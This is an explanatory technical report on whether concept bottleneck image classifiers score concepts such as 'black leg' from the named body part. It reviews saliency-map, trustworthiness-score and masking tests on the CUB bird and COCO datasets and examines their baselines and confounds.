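# Whether concept predictors in concept bottleneck models detect concepts from the right evidence

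## What would it mean for a concept predictor to use the right evidence?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts that people named in advance, such as "black leg" or "curved beak", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. It revived an idea that researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009, before end-to-end networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, became more accurate. The design is appealing because a person can inspect and correct the scores. For example, a radiologist who uses a CBM to grade knee arthritis can check whether it has scored a bone spur as present, and change the score if the "spur" is only an artefact of the x-ray.

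All of this depends on each score measuring what its name suggests. A score for "black leg" may be right because the network detects a black leg, or because it recognises the species from the head and birds of that species have black legs. Since 2021 several research groups have built tests to tell these cases apart.

### One photograph, from pixels to species

The concept predictor, g, turns a photograph's pixels, x, into one number per concept. For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts and adapted Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network, to serve as g. A squashing function maps each number to the range 0 to 1, and users usually read the resulting concept score as the probability that the concept is present. Suppose a photograph of a blue jay gets 0.97 for "blue crown", 0.94 for "black leg" and 0.03 for "red wing".

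The label predictor, f, receives only the concept outputs. In the bird model, it is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every concept's value by a weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and the photograph can affect the label only through the concepts.

A user who sees in the picture that the legs are grey can lower "black leg", raise "grey leg" and let f recompute the species. Koh and colleagues call this test-time intervention. On knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the recorded readings cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They expected such corrections to work only where the model's concepts align with the real ones, and they estimated that alignment by concept accuracy, the share of concept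 predictions that agree with the concept labels. A footnote warns that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set, a problem that much of the later research on CBMs examines.

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the species from the true concept labels.
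- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the outputs that g actually produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, so that the label error also shapes the concept scores.

On birds, all three training methods gave a concept error of about 3%. Joint training had the lowest species error, at 19.9% compared with roughly 24% for the other two, while a comparable network without concepts reached 17.5%. None of the three training objectives includes a term for which part of the image the predictor uses, so a predictor that detects "black leg" from the leg and one that detects it from the head have the same loss whenever their scores agree.

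### The bird dataset

Most of the tests use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) describes 11,788 photographs from Flickr, covering 200 species. A crowd worker answered questions about each photograph in 28 groups, such as belly colour with its 15 options, and the answers yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. Most attributes concern the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Workers also marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts, and the dataset records the median position over five workers. These part keypoints make CUB useful here because the training objectives above ignore them, so researchers can use them afterwards as an independent record of where the evidence lies.

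Few CBMs use all 312 attributes. The workers who labeled the photographs were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the "black wing" label, every crow photograph got it. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. These labels are class-level, meaning they are identical for every image of a species. The knee x-rays and the original version of CUB have instance-level labels, which describe each image individually.

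Under class-level labels, a model that has identified the species can fill in all 112 concepts from a lookup table. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that such a model could reach 100% concept accuracy without checking any attribute in the photograph. The vote also creates label errors, since a photograph of a crow with its wings out of frame is still labeled "black wing".

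### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A concept score is grounded if it depends on visible evidence for the named concept. A grounded score can still be wrong, for example if a predictor uses only the leg but classifies dark grey as black. The species lookup is always correct, but it isn't grounded because it doesn't rely on anything a user would check. Someone who asks whether a model "really sees" the black leg could mean any of four properties.

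The simplest requirement is that the predictor's score is correct, meaning it agrees with the label. Concept accuracy measures only this agreement, and with class-level labels, that means agreement with what is typical of the species.

A stricter requirement is that the concept score come from the part of the image that shows the concept. Researchers usually test this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each image region contributed to an output. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) was an early application of these maps to CBMs. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts how often a box of fixed size around the map's peak contains the annotated part. Errors in the saliency method affect both tests. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this problem with a network that computes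 each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they can trace the score to exactly that patch.

Masking and blurring tests also check whether the score falls when the evidence is removed. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's whole head from the image. A black or blurred patch makes any photograph unusual, which could lower the score by itself. Saralajew and colleagues therefore require a grounded score to fall further when the concept's part is missing than when a random or unrelated area is.

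A predictor can fail a removal test even when its saliency map looks right. Suppose it uses both the leg and the belly, and either is enough for a high score. The map may well peak on the leg, but hiding the leg barely changes the score.

The most demanding property is that the score changes with the attribute. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests this with synthetic images of CUB species in which one attribute has been swapped for another. In its opening example, a blue jay with a yellow crown, the CBM predicted exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay, including "blue crown". Location tests could not have settled this case, because a predictor might recognise blue jays by the beak and face. Its "blue crown" score would then come from the head and drop sharply when the head is masked, so it would pass both location tests even though it was detecting the species.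 This failure shows up only on an image where the crown colour differs from the species' usual one.

### What counts as the concept's own region

Tests of place and removal need a definition of the right place. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) provides one. It defines a concept's local region in an image as a minimal set of input features (here, pixels) that is enough to predict the concept fully. The paper calls the existence of such regions in a dataset "locality" and tests whether models respect it. In a model that fully respects locality, each concept score depends only on that concept's local region. Two images with identical pixels in the leg region would therefore get the same score for "black leg", even if they differed elsewhere. The paper measures departures from this ideal using adversarial changes, swaps between real images,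 and masks.

Statistical sufficiency is too weak a reading of "suffices". Suppose every bird with a black head in a dataset has a black tail, and no other bird does. The head pixels then predict "black tail" without error, so they suffice statistically, and the head qualifies as a local region for the tail concept. A predictor that used only the head would therefore satisfy locality, even though the definition was meant to rule out such predictors.

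Real data need not be that extreme. A theorem by Raman and colleagues shows how quickly weaker correlations add up. Call a known value of another concept, such as "black head: present", a clue if it occurs in at least a share β of images and, where it occurs, settles the target concept with probability at least 1 − α. Given s such clues, the theorem states that some predictor can score the target from the other concepts alone with an error of at most

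α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, if they occur independently. With α = 0.02, β = 0.5 and six clues, the bound for a predictor that uses nothing from the part it names is 0.02 + 0.016, or about 3.6%. That is close to the concept error that Koh and colleagues reported on CUB. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and experiments are needed to show whether training produces one. Class-level labels make this outcome easy to reach, however, because any set of pixels that identifies the species is then statistically sufficient for all 112 concepts.

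So "suffices" has to refer to what the concept means. The local region of "black tail" is the tail, because the tail's appearance determines whether the concept is true. If someone painted the tail white and left the head unchanged, the concept would become false, although the head would still "predict" it. Raman and colleagues clearly intend this reading, since they write that features outside the region have no impact on whether the concept is truly present. In practice, researchers use annotations to identify the local region, and on CUB they take the area around the keypoint for the relevant part.

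The definition fits two kinds of case badly. In the first, the evidence isn't visible, as when a branch hides the tail whose colour is to be predicted. A grounded predictor should then be uncertain, but training on class-level labels favours a confident answer. In the second, the concept has no particular location, as with a bird's overall size. For these global concepts, Raman and colleagues set the local region equal to the whole image. Every predictor then satisfies locality trivially, because nothing lies outside the region, and they leave these concepts out of their study. A global concept can still be predicted from the wrong evidence, since a score for "small" may come from recognising a sparrow. Masking cannot help much there, and the useful test is to change the attribute itself.

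### Ungrounded scores and leakage

A better-known concern about CBMs is leakage, where concept scores can carry information about the label beyond what the concepts themselves express. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as whatever soft scores (probabilities) add to the prediction of the label once the hard scores (0 or 1) are known. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms. In concepts-task leakage, a score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, and in interconcept leakage, it carries more information about another concept than the true values would.

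Leakage can occur even when a concept score is grounded in the right evidence. Suppose a predictor uses only the leg, and gives 0.99 to jet-black legs and 0.85 to slightly paler ones. Both scores count as "black leg" being present. If the paler shade is typical of one species, f can use the difference in scores to help identify that species, and a user who sees "black leg" in both cases can't tell that it did.

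Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much information such gradations can hold. They trained a CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on data that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were always absent, so their true values were useless for the task and accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, even though the concept predictor was trained first, without any knowledge of the task. The experiment is good evidence of leakage but provides little evidence about grounding, because a predictor trained without any fours can hardly have learned what one looks like.

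The opposite case is the species lookup with hard outputs. A network recognises the species from the head and outputs that species' row of zeros and ones. These outputs match the class-level labels exactly, so they contain no further information. Parisini and colleagues hold that a CBM with hard scores and independent training is free of leakage by definition, but this network predicts "black leg" without using evidence from the leg. Saralajew and colleagues add that a hard concept vector of this kind can still identify the species, so rounding the scores to 0 or 1 does not remove species information. Mahinpei and colleagues are also less confident in hard scores than the definition suggests, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple image data.

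Saralajew and colleagues argue that ungrounded scores also undermine test-time intervention. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, f learns to treat it as evidence of species. A user who inspects the beak and corrects the score then supplies a value with a different meaning from the one f was trained on. The researchers did not run interventions to measure this effect. The argument applies most directly to sequential and joint training, where f learns from the predicted scores. Under independent training, f learns from the concept labels, so a correction at least has the same meaning as the values f was trained on.

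## Where do saliency maps say concept predictors look?

Researchers first looked for the evidence a concept predictor uses by drawing saliency maps for single concepts. Saliency maps usually explain a network's final label, but they work on any output, including the score for "black leg". If the predictor uses the leg, the map should be brightest there. In most published examples it is bright somewhere else, although part of this mismatch may come from the maps themselves.

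### How the methods assign importance to pixels

The simplest method is the gradient, which measures how much the score S would change if one pixel changed slightly. When the score is already close to its maximum, small changes hardly move it, so even pixels that matter can get a gradient near zero.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x₀, often all black, which stands for the absence of any feature. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the real photograph x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how much each pixel changed:

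importance = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + t(x − x₀))/∂x dt

The importances of all pixels add up to the difference in score between the baseline and the photograph.

Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. By that stage the network has turned the image into a coarse grid, perhaps 14 by 14 cells, and holds many feature maps A_k over that grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each feature map to get a weight w_k, adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values:

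map = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k)

It then stretches the coarse result to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM++ is a later variant that computes the weights differently.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and works backwards through the network. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Users can choose among several rules for the division, and often apply different ones at different depths.

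### Example maps from bird models

Margeloiu and colleagues trained joint and independent CBMs on CUB. They drew saliency maps with Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. For "wing pattern", they made one map each for solid, spotted and striped, then averaged the three. The averaged map covered the whole bird in both models. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model.

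The independent model is the more informative of the two because the label error did not influence its concept predictor, so that error cannot be the reason its maps miss the named part.

However, this evidence consists of example maps for a handful of concepts, on training photographs where both models had predicted the concept correctly. The paper doesn't count how often maps miss the part the concept describes across the dataset. The examples therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that none of the concepts corresponds to anything meaningful in the image. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to CBMs.

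Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, also made saliency maps for concept predictors, using LRP. They trained one independent, one sequential and two joint CBMs on class-level CUB labels, with concept accuracies between 94.9% and 96.9%. Relevance generally spread over the whole bird and was often strongest at the eye. Different concepts also had similar maps. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the independent model gave "brown crown" and "pointed wings" scores of 0.997 and 0.998, and the two maps looked alike even though the crown and wings are in different places.

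Occasionally a map looked right, as when one joint model's map for "dagger-shaped bill" highlighted the bill in a photograph of an elegant tern. But the maps for some of the bird's other concepts highlighted the same features, so a user who saw only the bill map would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A convincing map for one concept is weak evidence unless the maps for unrelated concepts look different.

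In one of their cases, the bill of a Le Conte's sparrow is not visible in the photograph, yet the models correctly predicted that the bill is shorter than the head. The prediction must have been based on something else, such as the species or the fact that short bills are common, and we can conclude this without relying on the accuracy of any saliency map. The case doesn't show what the same models use when the bill is visible.

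Furby and colleagues also measured the distance from each map's brightest pixel (its peak) to the named part, which CUB marks as a point, and averaged the distances for each part. For the independent model, the LRP peaks were about 100 pixels away on average, in images 299 pixels wide. A peak placed at random in such an image would be about 114 pixels away on average from a part at the exact centre, and further from a part anywhere else (this calculation is not in the paper). So the LRP peaks were only somewhat closer to the named part than random ones.

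Plain gradients gave distances similar to LRP's, while Integrated Gradients gave distances about a third longer. All three methods explained the same network, so at least some of the distance must come from the choice of method.

Similar maps appear outside CUB. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for earlier CBMs trained without human concept labels, on images of birds, other animals and cars. Most of the maps highlight irrelevant regions or several parts at once. These are again selected examples, and the paper uses them to show the advantage of its own model.

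### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang and colleagues replaced examples with a count over the dataset. They kept only the CUB concepts that refer to a body part, and cropped each photograph to the bird so that all birds appear at about the same size. Their concept trustworthiness score then takes four steps:

1. For a concept c and an image x that has it, compute a localization map. For existing CBMs they used Grad-CAM++, which performed best among the related methods they tried.
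2. Stretch the map to the size of the image and find its highest point.
3. Draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around that point. Call it r_c(x).
4. Check whether the annotated part, p_c(x), lies inside the box. The result is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

The score averages these results over the images I_c that have the concept, and then over all C concepts:

score = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x in I_c} 1[p_c(x) lies inside r_c(x)]

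In the "gray forehead" example from the same paper, the map was concentrated on the bird's underparts. A box there would miss the forehead, so the image would count as 0.

Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark on eight backbones, the image-recognition networks that the concept predictors are built on. Five are convolutional networks and three (the two DeiT models and Swin-S) are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Besides the standard or "vanilla" CBM, they tested three variants. A hard CBM passes each concept to the label predictor as 0 or 1. A label-free CBM replaces human concept labels with the output of a language model and a vision-language model. A post-hoc CBM adds concepts to an already trained network by finding a direction in its features for each concept. The table gives the scores as percentages.

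| Backbone | Vanilla | Hard | Label-free | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 40.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 40.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 16.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

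The vanilla CBM scores between 11.7 and 26.2. It scores lowest with the Swin-S backbone, which gives it its highest species accuracy (81.5%), so better species recognition does not bring better-placed maps. A redesigned model from the same paper scores between 42.4 and 70.5, although its maps come from its own components instead of Grad-CAM++.

### What would a random box score?

A score of 26 is hard to judge because Huang and colleagues do not report a chance level. The estimates below are this report's own.

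They depend on the image width, which the paper's main text does not state. The same group used a very similar test, with a smaller box, in an earlier paper on networks that compare image parts with learned examples, *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023). Its supplement describes transformers that divide each image into a 14 by 14 grid. Those transformers normally use 16-pixel patches, which implies images 224 pixels wide. The benchmark probably used the same size, since it includes two of the same transformers.

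Suppose the centre of the box is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 224 by 224 image. The box then contains a given point whenever its centre lies within 45 pixels of that point, both horizontally and vertically. For a part at least 45 pixels from every edge, the chance is

90² / 224² = 8,100 / 50,176 ≈ 16%.

A part halfway along an edge has half that chance, and a part in a corner has a quarter of it. Because the photographs are cropped to the bird, beaks and tails often lie near an edge. If the parts were spread evenly over the image, a random box would contain the right one about 13% of the time. With images 299 pixels wide, the 16% would fall to about 9%.

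At the likely image size, the vanilla CBM scores only modestly above chance with convolutional networks (18.9 to 26.2) and about at chance with transformers (11.7 to 13.7).

Random placement is also an easy baseline to beat. A more relevant baseline is a predictor that recognises the species from the head and infers every concept from the species. Of the 112 concepts that Furby and colleagues list, about 100 name a body part, and 24 of these concern the bill, eye, forehead, crown or head pattern. If the map always peaked on the head and the box covered the whole head, this predictor would pass on those 24 concepts and fail on most others, scoring about 24%. If the box also reached the throat and nape, which account for another 11 concepts, it would score about 35%.

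The vanilla CBM's results are therefore close to those expected from a predictor that looks at the same place for every concept. The hard and label-free variants are also below 35% on every backbone. Only the post-hoc CBM exceeds 35%, and it does so on four of the five convolutional networks.

The comparison also affects how to read a score of, say, 25. That score could come from every concept passing on a quarter of its photographs, or from the head-only predictor, which passes on the head concepts without being grounded in any of them. Huang and colleagues take such low scores to mean that most of the model's concepts are untrustworthy, but the scores don't show that the remaining quarter can be trusted.

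### Can the maps themselves be trusted?

The main objection to all of these results is that the saliency method may be at fault when a map is badly placed. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) explain in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that a map can miss the right region because the model uses the wrong evidence, because the saliency method misrepresents a model that uses the right evidence, or for both reasons. These cases can't be distinguished from the map alone.

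"Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation" compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM did best of the seven overall, but the peak of its saliency map fell inside the correct outline less often than the point a radiologist chose, with a hit rate 29.4% lower on average. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network classified images with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect), but the peak landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular.

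Birds' legs and bills are small and thin, so this is a concern for CUB. Saporta and colleagues suspect the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which must be stretched from 14 by 14 cells to x-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. That problem should be milder in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. A cell of such a grid is only 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, and a 90-pixel box leaves room for an error of that size.

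A different worry is that some maps depend more on the photograph than on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change completely. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients, failed, and its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised.

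With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the importances changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The outline remained because the formula above multiplies the gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the photograph's outlines appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

This weakens Margeloiu and colleagues' "wing pattern" example, where an Integrated Gradients map covered the whole bird, because the map might look much the same for a predictor that relied on the wing. Their "leg color" example is stronger evidence, since plain gradients missed the leg too. One of the LRP rules that Furby and colleagues used is also close to multiplying the input by the gradient, but plain gradients gave similar distances, so their distance result does not depend on LRP alone.

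Passing these tests shows only that a map responds to the network's weights, not that it highlights the right place. The tests are also disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their outcome depends on the task and data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version in which each image contains more than one object but only one determines the label. The maps highlighted that object. This is some reason to trust saliency maps when the competing evidence is well separated, but the parts of a bird are much closer together than two separate objects.

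Huang and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Both methods assume that a cell in the last feature map describes the corresponding position in the photograph. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a cell in a deep layer can receive information from most or all of the image. A peak at the leg may therefore reflect information from the head.

In work on part-comparing networks, Huang, Xue and colleagues measured how well the layout of deep layers matches that of shallow layers, which stay close to the pixels. For each layer, they recorded how similar every position was to every other, then compared the two sets of similarities. Agreement on CUB was between 10% and 23% for four backbones. Low agreement doesn't prove misalignment, because a deep layer should represent two differently lit patches of wing similarly even if their pixels differ. But it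 does mean that users of Grad-CAM cannot assume deep layers are aligned with shallow ones.

### What the maps can still show

Comparisons between models are safer than single scores, provided the backbone, images and saliency method stay the same. On ResNet152, the vanilla CBM scored 18.9 and the post-hoc CBM 40.1, both with Grad-CAM++. The method evidently picks up some information about location in this network, because otherwise both models should have scored close to chance. It is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the vanilla CBM's low score. On the transformers, though, all four types of CBM scored between 10 and 19, which could mean that every model uses the wrong evidence or that Grad-CAM++ does not work on these networks.

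Saralajew and colleagues avoided this problem with their single-patch networks. They counted a patch as correct if its distance from the annotated part was within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. With class-level labels, the patch was correct for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Scores for the body, wings and tail came mostly from the head. This shows, without a saliency method, that concept predictors can learn to use the wrong part. However, these networks are unusual, and an ordinary CBM can also combine evidence from several places, which no single patch would reveal.

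Saliency maps can still suggest which proxy cue a predictor might be using. For example, Furby and colleagues' maps often highlight the eye, which fits the reliance on the head that Saralajew and colleagues measured directly. Removing the suspected cue from the photograph is a good way to check such a suggestion, because removal tests have different weaknesses from maps.

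## Does the score depend on the named part or on the rest of the image?

If a score for "black leg" comes from the leg, it should change when the leg disappears and stay the same when something else disappears. Raman and colleagues turned this expectation into three metrics and applied them to synthetic shapes, bird photographs and everyday scenes. Saralajew and colleagues later ran a related test by blurring parts of birds. Both groups found concept scores that change little when the named part is altered, but they disagree about how to interpret some of the smallest changes.

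### Three ways to disturb an image

Write g(x)_j for the score of concept j in image x, and L_j(x) for that concept's local region.

Locality leakage measures the worst case. It keeps the pixels in the local region fixed, lets all other pixels take any value, and records the largest change in the score, averaged over the k concepts:

locality leakage = (1/k) Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, over all x′ identical to x inside L_j(x)

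Raman and colleagues search for the worst x′ by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the free pixels in the direction that changes the score most. Locality leakage is different from the leakage of label information into concept scores.

Locality intervention uses no artificial images. It compares x with other images x* from the dataset that have the same label for concept j, and takes the largest difference over images and concepts:

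locality intervention = max_j max |g(x*)_j − g(x)_j|, over all x* with the same label for concept j

Locality masking covers one region with a fixed colour, usually black. Relevant masking covers the concept's own region, and irrelevant masking covers the region of some other concept i:

relevant masking = average over j of |g(x with L_j covered)_j − g(x)_j|

irrelevant masking = average over j and i of |g(x with L_i covered)_j − g(x)_j|

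Suppose a photograph gets 0.94 for "black leg", and the score then changes as follows.

| What replaces the photograph | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The same leg, with all other pixels altered by gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| A photograph of another bird labeled "black leg" | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| The original with the leg covered | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| The original with the head covered | 0.79 | 0.15 |
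| The original with the belly covered | 0.89 | 0.05 |

For this concept and image, locality leakage is 0.80 and locality intervention is 0.35. Relevant masking is 0.10, and irrelevant masking is also 0.10 (the average of 0.15 and 0.05), so covering the leg affects the score no more than covering another part does on average. If the predictor used only the leg, locality leakage and irrelevant masking would both be 0, and relevant masking would be large.

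### Shapes that predict nothing about each other

Raman and colleagues began with synthetic images in which each object is a triangle or a square and has its own place. The shapes are independent, so a square on the left appears equally often with a triangle or a square on the right. Every image has the same task label, so the label error gives the concept predictor no information about the shapes.

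The networks learned the concepts perfectly, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 for all of them and reached 1.0 for the deepest. In the deepest network, gradient ascent could turn a confident "square" prediction into a confident "triangle" prediction without changing the shape itself. The researchers also tested two CBM variants. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number and passes these vectors to the label predictor. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) attaches an uncertainty to each concept. Both had about as much locality leakage as a four-layer CBM, though the ProbCBM had somewhat less than the CEM.

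This is surprising because the other shapes are useless as evidence, whereas on CUB the head can help a predictor infer leg colour. Raman and colleagues suggest that large networks memorise irrelevant features of their training images.

A simpler possibility is that the network is responding to patterns that were absent from its training images. In those images, the area outside a concept's region contained only triangles, squares and white background, so the network was never trained to ignore anything else. Gradient ascent fills that area with unfamiliar patterns, to which neural networks often respond erratically. A network could therefore predict each shape from its own region in every ordinary image and still have a locality leakage of 1.

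Raman and colleagues partly addressed this objection by adding a penalty that kept the altered pixels close to white, the dataset's background colour. Stronger penalties reduced locality leakage, but it remained high even with fairly mild changes, so the effect does not require a grossly distorted image. However, a faint pattern chosen to mislead the network is also unlike anything in the training data, so the result is still closer to a test of adversarial robustness than a test of what the network normally uses.

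Measures based on unaltered images can miss differences between networks. Two existing impurity measures, OIS and NIS, compare concept predictions with the true concepts to detect unwanted information about other concepts. Across networks of different depths, OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, while locality leakage varied widely.

The locality intervention experiment gives better evidence of reliance on other regions because it uses only ordinary images. Raman and colleagues used images with four objects, each a triangle or a square, and left some of the 16 possible arrangements out of training. Networks trained on half of the arrangements had a concept error of 25%. The locality intervention metric fell to 0 only when training included about 75% of the arrangements.

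A predictor that detected each shape only from its own region would work just as well on a new arrangement, since each region would look the same as it did in training. These networks must have used the other shapes too, probably because some arrangements were left out of the training set. Leaving some out can make the shapes in the remaining arrangements predictive of one another.

The metric is harder to use on photographs, because it fixes the concept's label but not the pixels in its region. Two birds can both have the label "black leg" while one stands in sunlight and the other in tall grass. With class-level labels, the second bird's legs may not be visible at all. A predictor that used only the leg should give the two photographs different scores, and the metric would count this as a failure. Because the metric takes a maximum, a single odd photograph can also determine the result.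 This is less of a problem with simple shapes, because squares look much alike. Raman and colleagues used locality intervention only on the synthetic data, saying that suitable real images are hard to find.

### Covering parts of birds and everyday objects

For photographs, they used masks. On CUB, they masked a circle around the relevant part's keypoint, with a radius of 30% of the image's side. They left pixels closer to another part's keypoint unmasked, so that a mask for the throat would not also hide the beak. A beak mask counts as relevant for every beak concept and irrelevant for concepts about other parts.

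The other dataset was COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with a box around each object. The researchers used 2,621 of these photographs and treated the presence of each of ten objects, such as forks and broccoli, as a concept. A relevant mask covers the object's whole box.

On CUB, the standard CBM's scores changed by 0.113 on average when the mask covered the named part and by 0.107 when it covered a different part, a difference of 0.006. On COCO, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095, a difference of 0.049. Covering the fork thus affects the "fork" score only somewhat more than covering another object does.

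It helps to know what a good predictor would score. Suppose a fifth of the concepts are present in a typical photograph, and a predictor that uses only the named part gives 1 or 0 whenever it sees that part. When the part is hidden, the best it can do is fall back on the base rate of 0.2. Present concepts then change by 0.8 and absent ones by 0.2, so the average change is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

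If the predictor instead treats a hidden part as a missing attribute, only the scores for present concepts change. Assuming a fifth of the concepts are present, the average change is 0.2. In both cases, irrelevant masks would cause no change. This calculation is not in the paper. By this standard, a relevant change of 0.113 is low, and an irrelevant change of 0.107 is high.

Some of the shortfall on CUB may come from the masks. The keypoints for the forehead, crown and beak are close together, so a mask that stops halfway to the next keypoint can leave part of the forehead visible. Raman and colleagues removed this restriction in a separate test on tail colour and tail shape, covering everything within a given radius of the tail's keypoint. They varied the radius from 1% to 30% of the image's side and looked only at predictions the model made with at least 75% confidence. They expected its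 confidence to drop towards 50% once the tail was covered.

Larger masks changed the scores more, but even large ones left the confident predictions mostly intact. In one photograph, a mask with a radius of 15% hides the tail completely, but the CBM still predicts the tail's colour confidently. Raman and colleagues suspect that it predicts a white tail from features such as the colour of the chest. They add that some CUB photographs don't show the tail, which encourages such predictions.

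They also tested whether the masks' black colour caused the results by replacing it with the mean colour of the whole dataset. They did not use the mean colour of each photograph because it might be bluish for a blue bird and so reveal the bird's colour. All the changes in scores became smaller, but the pattern stayed the same. Covering the back still had little effect on scores for back concepts, while covering the throat still affected scores for tail colour.

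### Masks can change a prediction by themselves

A mean-coloured circle is less conspicuous than a black one, but real photographs contain neither. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a mean value may not remove information, because a network can also respond to the pattern of the masks.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how strong this response can be. They blacked out small patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, on the results. The network labelled one photograph of a flatworm a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they removed. Its prediction often changed even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions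 were mostly unrelated to what was still visible.

In an experiment directly relevant to the CUB result, they ranked the regions of each image by importance in four ways, one of them random, and blacked out the top regions from each ranking. The convolutional network's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four rankings. The black patches themselves affected the predictions more than the loss of what they covered.

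The standard CBM could be a similar case, since it also uses a convolutional network and its scores also change by about the same amount wherever the mask is. Raman and colleagues take this to mean that the predictor uses the whole image to predict each concept. But the scores could also change this way if black circles disrupt the network in general and the named part has a modest effect of its own.

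Because the metric ignores the direction of each change, it can show no effect even when the named part matters. Suppose any mask raises or lowers a score by 0.10 with equal probability, and hiding the leg lowers it by a further 0.05. Covering the leg then either raises the score by 0.05 or lowers it by 0.15. The average size of the change is 0.10, the same as for an irrelevant mask. Averaging the signed changes would reveal the drop of 0.05.

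Signed changes in the score need a control too, because masking can itself shift predictions in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masks shift a classifier towards "healthy" even while the tumour remains visible. If masks shifted a concept predictor towards "absent" in the same way, its scores would fall even when the concept's own region was unmasked.

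Jain and colleagues found two remedies. One is to black out random patches during training, so that the model is familiar with masks. The other is to use a vision transformer, which can leave patches out of its input. The transformer's predictions stayed stable when irrelevant patches were missing, and the rankings became distinguishable. Either remedy would make the masking test for concept predictors more convincing.

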